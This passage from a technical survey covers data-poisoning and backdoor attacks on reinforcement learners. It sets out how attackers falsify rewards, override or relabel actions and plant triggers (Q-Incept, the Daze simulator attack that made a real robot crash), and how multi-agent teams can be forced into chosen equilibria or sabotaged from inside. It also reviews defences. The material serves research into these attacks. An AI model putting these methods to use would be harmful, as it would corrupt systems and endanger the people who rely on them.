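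Rangi and colleagues attribute this bound to BARBAR-RL, but it belongs to BrutePolicyElimination-RL, the other algorithm from Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for BARBAR-RL only against an attacker that commits to its attack before seeing the learner's policy for the episode. The argument still works once the algorithm's name is corrected.

Some learners can be attacked with less manipulation. For UCB-H, a popular algorithm with no special protection against corruption, Liu and Lai prove that an attacker can succeed by overriding actions alone, with the number of overrides growing only logarithmically, if the target policy meets their condition.

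### Changing the premises

If rewards are unbounded, the reward lever is enough on its own. In the example, the attacker can let the learner go to state 2 and report any reward below −0.1 for $a_2$, so that the later 0.6 no longer makes up for the loss.

An attacker that does not know the environment can choose a penalty large enough for any environment. Rangi and colleagues' attacker estimates the average rewards as it goes along. When the learner departs, it reports approximately

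$$\mu_{\text{target}}-\epsilon-(H-h)(\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{low}}),$$

where $\mu_{\text{target}}$ is the average reward for the target action, and $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest average rewards anywhere. (It uses cautious upper and lower estimates of all three.) The last term cancels the most that the learner could gain in the remaining steps. With exact estimates, the report in the example would be $-0.5-\epsilon$, lower than necessary but still effective. The attack cost is again of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

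An attacker that overstates the penalty does not need to learn where each action leads. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that faces a sequence of learners in an unknown environment. According to Rangi and colleagues, this attacker's cost is linear in $T$ because it first explores the environment to estimate both the rewards and the transitions.

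The reward lever needs only enough room below the target action's reward to cancel whatever the learner could gain later. With true rewards between 0 and 1, that gain is at most $H-h$, so a wide but finite range would be enough. Short tasks, and tasks in which one action has little effect on what follows, need less room.

Leaving target actions alone keeps the total manipulation small, because a successful attack makes the learner choose those actions most of the time. Without this restriction, the attacker can succeed in the example by changing only rewards, even though rewards are bounded. It reports 0 for $a_2$ and 0.35 instead of 0.25 for $a_1$ in state 1, so staying appears to be worth 0.7 and leaving 0.6. The learner adopts the target policy and truly earns 0.5 per episode from state 1, exactly as under the combined attack. But the attacker has to add 0.1 at both steps of every such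 episode, so the total manipulation grows linearly with the number of episodes.

However, some attacks that interfere with target actions have sub-linear cost. Suppose that every episode starts in state 1. The attacker could report 0 for $a_2$ everywhere, and 0.2 instead of 0.6 for $a_1$ in state 2. Leaving state 1 would then be worth at most 0.2, against 0.5 for staying. The learner would visit state 2 less and less often, so the attacker would rarely have to falsify the reward there. This one-lever attack breaks Rangi and colleagues' rule only in a state that the target policy never reaches, so their impossibility result depends on applying the rule to such states. If many episodes started in state 2, the attack would have a high cost. Staying there would be worth 0.4 and leaving 0.25, so the learner would keep choosing $a_1$ and the attacker would have to falsify its reward each time.

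Manipulating actions alone can also succeed if the attacker may override target actions. Liu and Lai describe an exchange attack that swaps the best action with the target action. In the example, the environment executes $a_2$ whenever the learner chooses $a_1$, and $a_1$ whenever it chooses $a_2$. The learner comes to prefer $a_1$, so the attack loss is sub-linear, but the attacker has to override almost every step. The environment keeps executing the best policy, so the learner earns 2 per episode from state 1. If the attacker withdrew, the learner's return would fall to 0.5, at least until it relearned.

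Rangi and colleagues' theorem is therefore about which target policies an attacker can impose with little manipulation, and it does not rank attacks by harm. An attacker can do as much damage with one lever as with two by using a linear amount of manipulation, and the exchange attack achieves its target without reducing the learner's reward.

The third premise can be relaxed. A learner whose regret is sub-linear but grows faster than $\sqrt T$ departs more often, and the bound on the attack cost rises in proportion. If its regret is linear, the bound no longer shows that the attack cost is low. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, where algorithms with known regret guarantees exist. Deep neural networks generally lack such guarantees, so determining whether the same logic applies to them partly requires experiments.

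### Deep networks and bounded rewards

The closest evidence comes from backdoor attacks, which corrupt training so that an agent performs its task normally but takes an action the attacker chose whenever a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of the training steps, called the poisoning rate. Success means something narrower here than in Rangi and colleagues' theorem, because the target policy applies only when the trigger is present.

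*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows that bounding rewards can make earlier attacks of this kind fail. In its counterexample, the agent chooses once between an ordinary action and the attacker's target action. The ordinary action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, for a discounted return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The target action ends the episode with no reward. If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the return of the target action to at most 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the ordinary action has a return of 99, so the attack fails. As in the two-state example, the attacker can change the immediate reward but not what comes afterwards.

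Manipulating actions as well as rewards does not always help the attacker. TrojDRL, an earlier attack by Kiourti and colleagues, changes rewards and also forces the agent to take the target action during some triggered steps. The agent tries the target action more often and sees its true consequences, so in the counterexample the two actions are still worth 1 and 99. Rangi and colleagues' override works differently because their learner attributes the result to the action it chose rather than the one the attacker substituted.

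Rathbun and colleagues' method, Q-Incept, breaks the same link from the other side. It waits until an episode is over and then edits the agent's record of it:

1. A separate network estimates which actions led to unusually high or low returns, and the attacker favours those steps when choosing where to insert the trigger.
2. If the action was better than average, the attacker relabels it as the target action and gives it the highest reward observed so far.
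3. If the action was worse than average and was not the target action, the attacker leaves the label alone and gives it the lowest reward observed so far.
4. The attacker adjusts the reward for the preceding step to limit the effect on the agent's ordinary behaviour.

The agent learns from a record in which taking the target action when the trigger was present led to good results. In the counterexample, the target action now appears to be worth $1+99=100$. Relabelling changes the learner's record but not the executed action, the reverse of an interceptor's override. Either way, the recorded action differs from the executed one, and the transition formula for an altered game describes this mismatch. Rathbun and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of their attack, every optimal policy takes the target action when the trigger appears and remains optimal when the trigger is absent.

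The experiments compared Q-Incept with TrojDRL and with SleeperNets, an earlier attack that changes rewards but not actions. The attacked agents were neural networks trained with PPO, a common policy gradient method, on four Atari games and three other tasks: defending a computer network (CAGE-2), merging into traffic (Highway Merge) and steering a simulated robot car (Safety Car). All three attacks had to keep false rewards within the range observed so far. The table gives the probability of the target action when the trigger was present, averaged over five training runs, at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested on each task.

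| Task | Poisoning rate | SleeperNets (rewards only) | TrojDRL (rewards and forced actions) | Q-Incept (rewards and relabelled actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0% | 4.4% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 61.6% |
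| Safety Car | 0.1% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 100% |

The results broadly fit the theory. Changing rewards was sufficient in Breakout, where the target action was to do nothing and a player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. In Frogger, where one wrong move can end the attempt, only relabelling worked reliably. Forcing actions gave TrojDRL no consistent advantage over SleeperNets, although the two attacks also calculate their false rewards differently.

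The differences were smaller at some lower poisoning rates. At 0.1% on Pacman, Q-Incept averaged 60% and the other two averaged 43% and 49%, with large variation between runs.

A more direct test on CAGE-2 removed only the relabelling from Q-Incept, keeping its choice of steps and its false rewards. The success rate fell from 93% to below 5%. This is good evidence that false rewards alone were not enough on CAGE-2, but the test covered only that task and does not show how well relabelling would work without false rewards.

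Q-Incept's weakest result, on Highway Merge, seems partly due to poor estimates of which actions were good. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained estimator from the start, the success rate rose from 62% to 93%. The attack also worked on DQN, an algorithm that stores and reuses old experience. On Q*bert, its success rate was 93% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and the agent's normal score was 14,092, compared with 13,724 without an attack.

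These attacks are not efficient in the sense used for interceptors, because at a fixed poisoning rate the number of poisoned steps grows linearly with the length of training, even if the attacker alters only three steps in a thousand. Q-Incept also interferes with the target action, which violates Rangi and colleagues' second premise. The experiments therefore support the mechanism behind the theorem but do not test the theorem.

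A newer attack shows that manipulating actions alone can work against deep networks too. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious developer who supplies the simulator in which an agent trains. Many simulators only receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code calculates the rewards, so the developer can neither see nor change them.

The Daze attack replaces the agent's actions whenever the trigger appears. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator instead executes an action that the agent would normally have chosen. If the agent does anything else, the simulator executes random actions for a while. Random behaviour is worse than competent behaviour in almost any useful task, so the agent learns to take the target action.

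Daze would work in the two-state example, where overrides alone failed under Rangi and colleagues' premises. Suppose an agent that has learned the best policy sees the trigger in state 1. Taking $a_1$ lets it continue as usual and earn 2, while taking $a_2$ leads to two random actions, worth 1.34 on average. Daze overrides the target action as well as the alternatives, so it can make the target action more valuable to the agent without changing any rewards.

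Rathbun and colleagues prove that Daze succeeds whenever random actions are never part of a best policy. They report that it matched or outperformed attacks that also alter rewards in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. They also transferred a backdoor from a simulator to a physical wheeled robot. The robot crossed an intersection safely without the trigger, but accelerated and crashed into another vehicle when the trigger appeared.

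## Forcing several learners into a chosen equilibrium

An attacker has to make the target policy look like the best one to a single learner, but with several learners it has to make the target an equilibrium. Even that may not be enough, because a game can have several equilibria and the agents may settle on a different one. In Stag Hunt, for example, hunting hares is already an equilibrium, but so is hunting the stag together. An attacker that wants everyone to hunt hares has to stop the stag hunt from being an equilibrium, because the agents could otherwise learn it instead.

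### A target with no rivals

Liu and Lai set three conditions for the altered game:

1. No agent can gain by departing from the target policy while the others follow it.
2. No other set of independently chosen policies is a Nash equilibrium.
3. If a shared signal coordinates the agents on policies that never include the target joint action, at least one agent could gain more than a fixed margin $\epsilon$ by ignoring the signal and committing to a policy of its own.

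The third condition is there because existing algorithms find only approximate coarse correlated equilibria. If one of these never involved the target, the agents could settle on that equilibrium and the attack loss would grow linearly. The conditions still permit some mixtures in which the agents play the target only part of the time. Liu and Lai's attacks rule these out too, at least in the states the agents reach.

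Rival equilibria are less of a problem in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) uses the fact that, in a one-round zero-sum game, a pair of fixed actions is the only Nash equilibrium if each player would do strictly worse by switching actions alone. This condition does not guarantee uniqueness in games where the players' interests partly coincide, such as Stag Hunt, where both fixed-action equilibria meet it.

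### One round: overriding actions is not enough

Liu and Lai's first counterexample is a one-round game between two agents that always receive the same reward as each other: 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents have no reason to defect. The attacker wants both to defect, which is the worst outcome for both.

The table gives the rewards the agents see, with Agent 1's first. An attacker who manipulates only actions changes every cooperation to defection. An attacker who manipulates only rewards reports a reward of 0 to any agent that cooperates. The combined attack does both.

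| Agents' choices | No attack | Actions only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect (target) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Only Agent 1 cooperates | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.1 |
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Overriding an action replaces one of the game's outcomes with another, and no outcome gives a reward below 0.1. The attacker can therefore make cooperation look as bad as defection, but never worse. If all rewards are equal, every policy is an equilibrium and the agents have no reason to prefer the target. To give defection an advantage of $\epsilon$, the attacker would also have to replace mutual defection with a better outcome in at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the rounds in which the agents already follow the target policy. The total amount of manipulation would then grow linearly with the number of rounds.

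This argument assumes a fixed margin $\epsilon$, so an attacker can get around it by shrinking the margin as the number of rounds $K$ grows. Suppose the attacker makes the environment execute mutual cooperation with probability $p$ when both agents defect and $p/2$ when only one does, and mutual defection otherwise. Defecting then earns an agent $0.45p$ more than cooperating, whatever the other does. An agent whose regret is about $\sqrt K$ will cooperate at most about $\sqrt K/(0.45p)$ times. With $p=K^{-1/4}$, the attack cost and the attack loss both grow no faster than $K^{3/4}$, which is sub-linear. Over 10 million rounds, $p$ would be 1.8%. Manipulating actions alone can therefore be enough in this game if the attacker knows how fast the agents' regret grows, although the combined attack has a lower attack cost, of order $\sqrt K$, against the same agents.

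Manipulating rewards is enough without any such refinement. A cooperating agent sees a reward of 0 and a defecting agent sees at least 0.1, so defection is strictly better whatever the other agent does. Cooperating also cannot bring a higher reward in a later state. The attacker interferes less as the agents stop cooperating.

### Two steps: falsifying rewards is not enough

The second counterexample adds a later state in which departing from the target does increase the agents' reward. Two agents again receive identical rewards, and the target is again for both to defect everywhere. In the starting state, mutual defection gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to a poor state with probability 0.9 and a good state with probability 0.1. Any other joint action reverses these probabilities. At the second step, mutual defection gives 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the good one. In all three states,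 mutual cooperation gives 1 and one-sided cooperation gives 0.5. The attacker must keep the average rewards that the agents see between 0 and 1.

An agent that follows the target can expect

$$0.2+0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9=0.38.$$

The table compares this with a departure in which one agent cooperates at the first step and both agents defect at the second. The attacker does not change the target actions or their rewards.

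| Attacker's levers | Value of the target | Lowest value of the departure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| Actions only | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Rewards only | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.18 |

If the attacker can only falsify rewards, it can report 0 for the cooperation itself, but the agents still usually end up in the good state, where they can expect 0.82. The attacker would have to change the rewards for the target actions as well. Liu and Lai show that the total change to the rewards then grows linearly with the number of episodes. The attacker either changes a second-step target reward by more than 0.1 in a fixed share of episodes, or keeps those changes to 0.1 or less and has to raise the first-step reward for mutual defection from 0.2 to at least 0.48, a change of at least 0.28 per episode.

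Instead of raising the first-step reward, the attacker can make a smaller total change by making the good state look worse, reporting slightly less than 0.35 instead of 0.9 for mutual defection there. Agents that follow the target reach this state in only a tenth of episodes, so the change averages about 0.055 per agent per episode. The total still grows linearly with the number of episodes, and a shrinking margin would not help, because the attacker has to close a fixed gap of 0.44 before it can create any margin.

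In Rangi and colleagues' single-learner example, a similar trick had a sub-linear cost if every episode began in the same state, because the target policy never reached the state with the false reward. Here, the agents keep reaching the good state by chance, so Liu and Lai's result about reward manipulation doesn't depend on Rangi and colleagues' rule that the attacker must leave target actions alone.

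When the attacker can manipulate both actions and rewards, it changes cooperation to defection, so the agents can expect only 0.18 from the second step, and it reports a reward of 0 for the first step. Deviating from the target is therefore worth 0.18 in total, compared with 0.38 for following it.

### The combined attack and its bounds

The general rule applies the single-learner attack to each agent separately. Whenever an agent departs from its target action, the attacker replaces the agent's action with the target action and reports a reward of 0 to the agent. A gray-box attacker can do this because the attack requires only the target policy.

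Under this rule the environment always executes the target joint action $\pi^\dagger(s)$, even before the agents have learned anything. If the agents choose the joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$, agent $i$ can expect

$$\tilde Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=\mathbb 1\left(a_i=\pi_i^\dagger(s)\right)R_i\left(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\right)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^\dagger(s))}\left[\tilde V_i(s')\right],$$

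where $\tilde V_i(s')$ is the value of the next state in the altered game. The second term is the same whichever action the agent chooses. The first is the average reward for the target action if the agent chose it and 0 otherwise. Neither term depends on what the other agents chose, so each agent effectively faces a single-learner problem in which its target action is strictly best. This removes the rival equilibria, provided that every target action has a positive average reward.

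The bounds on the attack follow from the agents' regret, as they do for a single learner. Let $R_{\min}$ be the lowest average reward that any agent receives for a target action. An agent whose regret is at most $\mathcal R(T)$ departs from the target at most $\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ times, so for all $m$ agents together

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Loss}_1]\le \frac{m\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}},\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Cost}]\le\frac{2m\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

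In the three-state game, $R_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 2, so the loss is at most $20\,\mathcal R(T)$ and the cost at most $40\,\mathcal R(T)$. Both are sub-linear whenever the regret is. The argument uses only each agent's own regret and does not require the agents to reach an equilibrium.

### When the attacker does not know the best target

Liu and Lai's black-box attacker starts without a target policy and attacks in two phases. During the first $\tau$ episodes, it overrides the agents' actions to explore the game and estimates upper and lower limits on what each policy could achieve. Meanwhile, it reports a reward of 1 for every action, so the agents learn no preference among their actions. It then chooses the policy with the narrowest gap between these limits as the target of the combined attack for the remaining episodes.

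Exploring for longer produces a better target but leaves the agents untrained for longer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the attacker's total shortfall over $K$ episodes is

$$\tau+\sqrt K+\frac{K}{\sqrt\tau}.$$

The first term comes from exploring, the second from the agents' departures during the attack phase, and the third from choosing an imperfect target. The first and third terms balance at $\tau=K^{2/3}$, which makes both the attack loss and the attack cost of order $K^{2/3}$. For 10 million episodes, this means exploring for about 46,000.

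Liu and Lai prove this result for V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns from its own actions and rewards. The constants they omit from the $K^{2/3}$ bound include the square root of the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### When one lever is enough

Liu and Lai also describe two attacks that each manipulate either actions or rewards, but not both, and give sufficient conditions for them to succeed. Both attacks do not interfere when every agent follows the target policy, and both require detailed knowledge of the game.

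The *d-portion attack* manipulates only actions. It works if, in every state and at every step, some joint action is worse than the target for every agent. When any agent departs from the target, the attacker replaces the whole joint action with either the target or this worse action. With $m$ agents, each additional agent that departs raises the probability of the worse action by $1/(2m)$. For two agents, the probability is 25% if one departs and 50% if both do. To prove that the attack has sub-linear cost and loss, Liu and Lai also require the penalty at each step to be at least as large as all later penalties combined.

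The *η-gap attack* uses only rewards. When any agent departs, the attacker gives every agent the average reward for the target joint action, but deducts

$$\eta+(H-h)\Delta_R$$

from those that departed. Here $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game, and $H-h$ is the number of steps left. The deduction has the same form as in Rangi and colleagues' reward-only attack on a single learner, and outweighs anything that the agent could gain later. The condition is that the target reward must always be large enough to absorb the deduction without falling below 0. In a one-round game, any positive target reward is enough. In a ten-step game, the deduction at the first step exceeds $9\Delta_R$, so the attack is possible only if all average rewards lie within about 0.11 of one another.

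The bounds for the three attacks differ most in how they depend on the number of agents. In the table, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest amount that any agent loses when the environment executes the bad alternative instead of the target.

| Attack | Bound on attack loss | Bound on attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | $m\,\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ | $2m\,\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ |
| η-gap (rewards only) | $m\,\mathcal R(T)/\eta$ | $m^2\,\mathcal R(T)/\eta$ |
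| d-portion (actions only) | $2m^2\,\mathcal R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ | $2m^3\,\mathcal R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ |

These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the combined attack always requires the least manipulation. The difference arises because the combined attack interferes only with the agents that depart, while the other two may change the actions or rewards of the whole team when one agent departs. The d-portion attack also penalizes each departure only weakly, since one agent's departure has only a small effect on the actions the environment executes.

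Manipulating rewards achieves more when the agents learn from recorded data. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that edits the rewards in a data set before the agents see it. The attacker makes each agent's target action better than its alternatives by a fixed margin, whatever the other agents do, and a linear program finds the smallest change that achieves this. The data must include every joint action in every state. Success has a different meaning here, because the attacker may edit the rewards for target actions and aims to minimise the total change to a fixed data set.

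Wu and colleagues also show why attacking each agent separately can be wasteful. In their example, an agent receives 3 or 1 for its target action and 2 or 0 for the alternative, depending on what the other agent does. The target action is better by 1 in both cases, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. An attacker that ignored the other agent's actions would see only that the target action sometimes yields 1 and the alternative sometimes yields 2, and would change rewards unnecessarily. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) also considers changes to rewards alone and leaves changes to transition probabilities as an open problem.

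### Experiments with V-learning agents

Liu and Lai tested the three attacks on V-learning agents in the three-state game, with two targets. They report runs of 10 million episodes, although their plots for this game stop at one million.

In case 1, the target was mutual defection everywhere. Neither sufficient condition holds. Mutual defection is already the worst outcome in the poor state, so the d-portion attack has nothing worse to substitute. The η-gap attack would need to deduct more than 0.9 from a first-step reward of 0.2. The combined attack's cost and loss grew sub-linearly, while the other two attacks' cost and loss grew linearly.

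In case 2, the target was to cooperate in the starting and poor states and defect in the good one. Both conditions hold in the states the agents can reach at each step, because every target action has a worse alternative and the first-step reward of 1 is large enough to allow a deduction of $0.9+\eta$ for any $\eta$ up to 0.1. The cost and loss of all three attacks grew sub-linearly. The plotted totals stay below 12,000 over one million episodes, in which the two agents made four million choices.

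These results agree with the theory, but case 1 shows only that two particular attacks fail in a game that violates their conditions. It does not test other attacks that manipulate only actions or only rewards, such as overriding a slowly shrinking share of the target actions.

Another experiment used three simulated robots that collect empty cans. Each robot has high or low energy, which gives eight states, and chooses between two actions at each of six steps. A robot with high energy earns an average of 0.4 for waiting. If it searches, it earns 0.2 plus an equal share of 0.9 among all the searching robots. Searching drains its battery with probability 0.3 during the first three steps (daytime) and 0.7 during the last three (night).

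The attacker tried either to maximise the first robot's rewards or to minimise those of the other two. For each goal, Liu and Lai compared an attacker that knew the best target policy with one that had to find it by exploring. Over 10 million episodes, cost and loss grew sub-linearly in all four cases, and Liu and Lai report that the exploring attacker nearly matched the informed one. The attack cost stayed below 9 million, while the robots made 180 million choices. A robot that searches alone earns 1.1 on average, above the limit of 1 that the theorems assume, so the attack also worked slightly outside those assumptions. The experiment did not test manipulating only actions or only rewards, so it shows that the combined attack works with three agents but not that it needs both kinds of manipulation.

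All these games are small enough to list every state and action. Liu and Lai suggest, without testing it, that the combined attack could also work in large or continuous environments, where the attacker would scale the reward according to the distance between the chosen action and the target instead of reporting 0.

### Learners designed to withstand corruption

Liu and Lai leave defences to future work. They argue that agents with no prior knowledge of the game would find the combined attack hard to detect, because the altered game is an ordinary Markov game. The black-box version is easier to detect, since the game appears to change when exploration ends. An agent that knew something about its task might also notice the basic attack, because the agent's choices would never affect what happened next and every departure from the target would earn a reward of exactly 0.

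Other researchers have designed algorithms that tolerate some corruption without detecting it. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, study repeated one-round games in which players may depart from what their algorithm recommends. Let $C_x$ and $C_y$ be the total departures of the two players in a zero-sum game. Apart from terms that depend only on the number of actions, player $x$'s regret is at most of order

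$$\sqrt{C_x+C_y}+C_x.$$

The other player's departures therefore matter only through their square root, while player $x$'s own departures count in full. The algorithm does not need an advance estimate of the amount of corruption. Tsuchiya and colleagues extend the method to games with more players and to false payoffs, which covers both kinds of interference. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) obtains a similar square-root dependence on the opponent's departures.

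If the total corruption in the zero-sum game is sub-linear, the average play of Tsuchiya and colleagues' algorithms approaches a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Liu and Lai's attacker can still impose a target of its choice with a sub-linear amount of manipulation, because the agents it faces observe less. They see a reward only for the action they chose, so the attacker needs to lie only when an agent departs from the target. Tsuchiya and colleagues' players learn the expected payoff of every available action after each round. To make cooperation look bad to them, an attacker would have to falsify its payoff in every round, even when nobody cooperates, so the corruption would be linear.

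*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium if the total corruption remains finite. The result does not cover attacks whose total corruption grows without bound, even if it grows only as $\sqrt T$.

When agents learn from recorded data, the share $\epsilon$ of corrupted records limits the damage. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, let an attacker replace that share of the records with arbitrary data, including false actions, rewards and next states. They prove that every algorithm can end up a distance of order $Hd\epsilon$ from equilibrium, where $d$ is the number of features that describe each state and joint action. Their algorithms come close to this limit if the data cover an equilibrium and each player's departures from it well enough.

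A sequel by Nika, Mandal and colleagues, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), extends the approach to any number of agents. Here the data contain no rewards, only labels for which of two recorded episodes each agent prefers. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent departures from it, corruption adds error of order $n\sqrt\epsilon$ for $n$ agents. The method for finding a Nash equilibrium is too slow in practice, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster one for coarse correlated equilibria, with the same dependence on $\epsilon$.

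When agents gather their own data, the combined attack removes the coverage that these guarantees need. The environment always executes the target actions, so the agents never see a true outcome of any other choice. All their data about the alternatives is therefore false, even though false records may be a tiny share of the total.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) assumes no limit on the amount of interference. An unknown group of team members can replace their own actions after seeing the team's plan. The learner sees the plan, the true rewards and the states, but not the executed actions, and it looks for the plan with the best worst-case return. Over $K$ episodes, its expected shortfall is at most of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithms, plus a term for how much milder the actual attack was than the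 worst possible one. Here $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of joint actions.

Sun and Wang prove that no learner can avoid the extra term. They construct two situations that look identical to the learner. In at least one of them, its worst-case shortfall grows linearly even though it does as well as possible against the attack it actually faces. A saboteur that holds back during training can therefore leave the team unprepared. The method addresses only the manipulation of actions, since the rewards in this model are always true.

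### An attacker that cannot reach everyone

The combined attack requires an interceptor that can override every agent's actions and change every agent's rewards. Suppose the interceptor in the one-round game can manipulate only Agent 1. Whenever Agent 1 cooperates, the interceptor changes the action to defection and reports a reward of 0, so Agent 1 learns to defect. Agent 2 still receives its true rewards, which are now 0.5 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate, and the agents never settle on mutual defection.

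## An attacker inside the team: acting and paying

An attacker inside the team can manipulate only its own actions and the rewards it gives other agents. Nikkhoo and colleagues tested four ways of doing this, one at a time, on teams of LIO agents. They used Escape Room, with TurtleBot3 robots simulated in Gazebo, and the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 10 runs per environment. One agent was the attacker, while the others kept learning and giving rewards by LIO's usual rules.

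| Tactic | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring payments ("partial communication") | Learns only from its environment reward, but still pays its teammates by the LIO rule | The attacker earns more than its teammates, and the team solves ER(2,1) and ER(4,2) sooner |
| Constant payment ("fake incentive reward") | Pays every teammate 50 at every step, whatever they do | Some early successes, then a success rate near zero |
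| Doing nothing ("bypass policy") | Stays at the starting point | No successes in ER(2,1) or ER(4,3), but the team still succeeds in ER(4,2) |
| Minimising its own reward ("reverse policy") | Adjusts its policy to lower its total reward instead of raising it | Success collapses in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), but the team still succeeds in ER(4,2) |

Only the constant payment puts anything false into the teammates' rewards. The other three tactics work through the attacker's own behaviour.

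### Ignoring payments can help the team

The attacker's teammates can no longer influence it by giving it rewards, although it can still influence them. In Escape Room, no reward from teammates can offset such an agent's penalty for pulling the lever, so it has a strong incentive to head for the door and leave the lever to someone else.

This made the team learn faster. In ER(4,2), the average LIO team needed 14,000 episodes to reach the best total reward, while the team with the attacker needed 10,500, or 25% fewer. In ER(2,1), the number fell from 20,000 to 12,500, or by 37.5%. Nikkhoo and colleagues give a single figure for each case, without the spread across runs, and no times for ER(4,3).

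In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the attacker reached its maximum reward of 0 per round. This requires defecting while its partner cooperates, which gives the pair a total of −3 instead of the −2 they would get by both cooperating. Yang and colleagues had already seen this outcome when they paired an LIO agent with a learner that could not send payments. An LIO agent that ignores its partner's payments is in much the same position as one whose partner cannot pay. The tactic doesn't reduce the team's total in Escape Room because the best solution there needs unequal roles anyway, whereas the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs both agents to cooperate.

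Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the speed-up to how LIO agents react to one another. Each agent keeps adjusting its behaviour to payments that are themselves changing, and this can go on for a long time before the team learns the task. An agent that ignores payments behaves more steadily, so the others have less to adjust to.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 2026 paper repeats the convergence times from 2023, which show that the team got faster but not why. Li and colleagues also say they saw the effect in games with "sufficient redundancy", meaning teams with members to spare, but the larger gain came in ER(2,1), where the team needs both robots.

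A simpler possible explanation is that when one agent can't be paid to pull the lever, it is clear from the start which agent will pull it. Two identical LIO agents in ER(2,1) have to work this out. Testing a team with roles assigned in advance, in which every agent still accepts payments, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Doing nothing, and how many agents a team can spare

Since Escape Room needs $M$ agents at the lever and one at the door, the redundancy of a team of $N$ is

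$$N-(M+1).$$

The number of robots the team can lose is $N-M^\star$, where $M^\star$ is the number the task requires. It is 0 in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), where one idle robot blocks the task, and 1 in ER(4,2), where the other three can manage. The results in the table follow this division exactly. Li and colleagues state the condition slightly wrongly when they write that success depends on whether the remaining $N-M^\star$ honest agents can complete the task, since one idle attacker leaves $N-1$ honest agents.

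A team can complete the task and still lose reward. Under Yang and colleagues' rules, every agent at the open door receives 10. In ER(4,2), two robots can pull the lever while the other two leave together, for a total of $20-2=18$. If one robot stays at the start, the best total is $10-2=8$. Nikkhoo and colleagues report that the team with an idle attacker still reached the optimal total reward, which would be true only if their version of the game counts a single exit as the optimum.

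They also describe the teammates sending negative payments to the idle robot to try to get it moving. LIO's payments can't normally be negative, so either the implementation differs or the plotted values subtract what the idle robot paid its teammates.

The attacker that minimises its own reward is more active. Its teammates perform gradient ascent on their rewards, but it performs gradient descent on its own. Its total includes the payments it receives, so it also has an incentive to act in ways that earn smaller payments. In Escape Room, a robot that keeps changing position while nobody holds the lever loses 1 per step, or 5 over a full episode. If it pulls the lever and a teammate leaves at once, it loses only 1. The attacker therefore minimises its reward by keeping the door shut. It can't do this in ER(4,2), because its three teammates can open the door and leave without it.

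Redundancy protects a team against a member that withholds its own contribution, but it helps much less against one that changes what the other members learn, as the attacker's constant reward is meant to do.

### Does a constant payment stop the receivers from learning?

Nikkhoo and colleagues chose a payment of 50 because it exceeds any reward in the game. They argue that the receiver's total reward is then roughly 50 whatever it does, so the gradient is zero and the receiver neither changes its policy nor explores. Li and colleagues say only that the gradient is approximately zero.

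The argument is mistaken because the size of a reward does not determine its effect on learning. Even a large payment changes the expected gradient only if some actions bring in more of it than others, which depends on how episodes end. The calculation below, which is in neither PIMbot paper, applies the policy gradient formula to the rules and settings that Yang and colleagues give for the two games.

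In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every episode lasts exactly five rounds. A payment of $C$ per round adds an amount $b_t$ to the return from round $t$, and $b_t$ depends only on how many rounds are left. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

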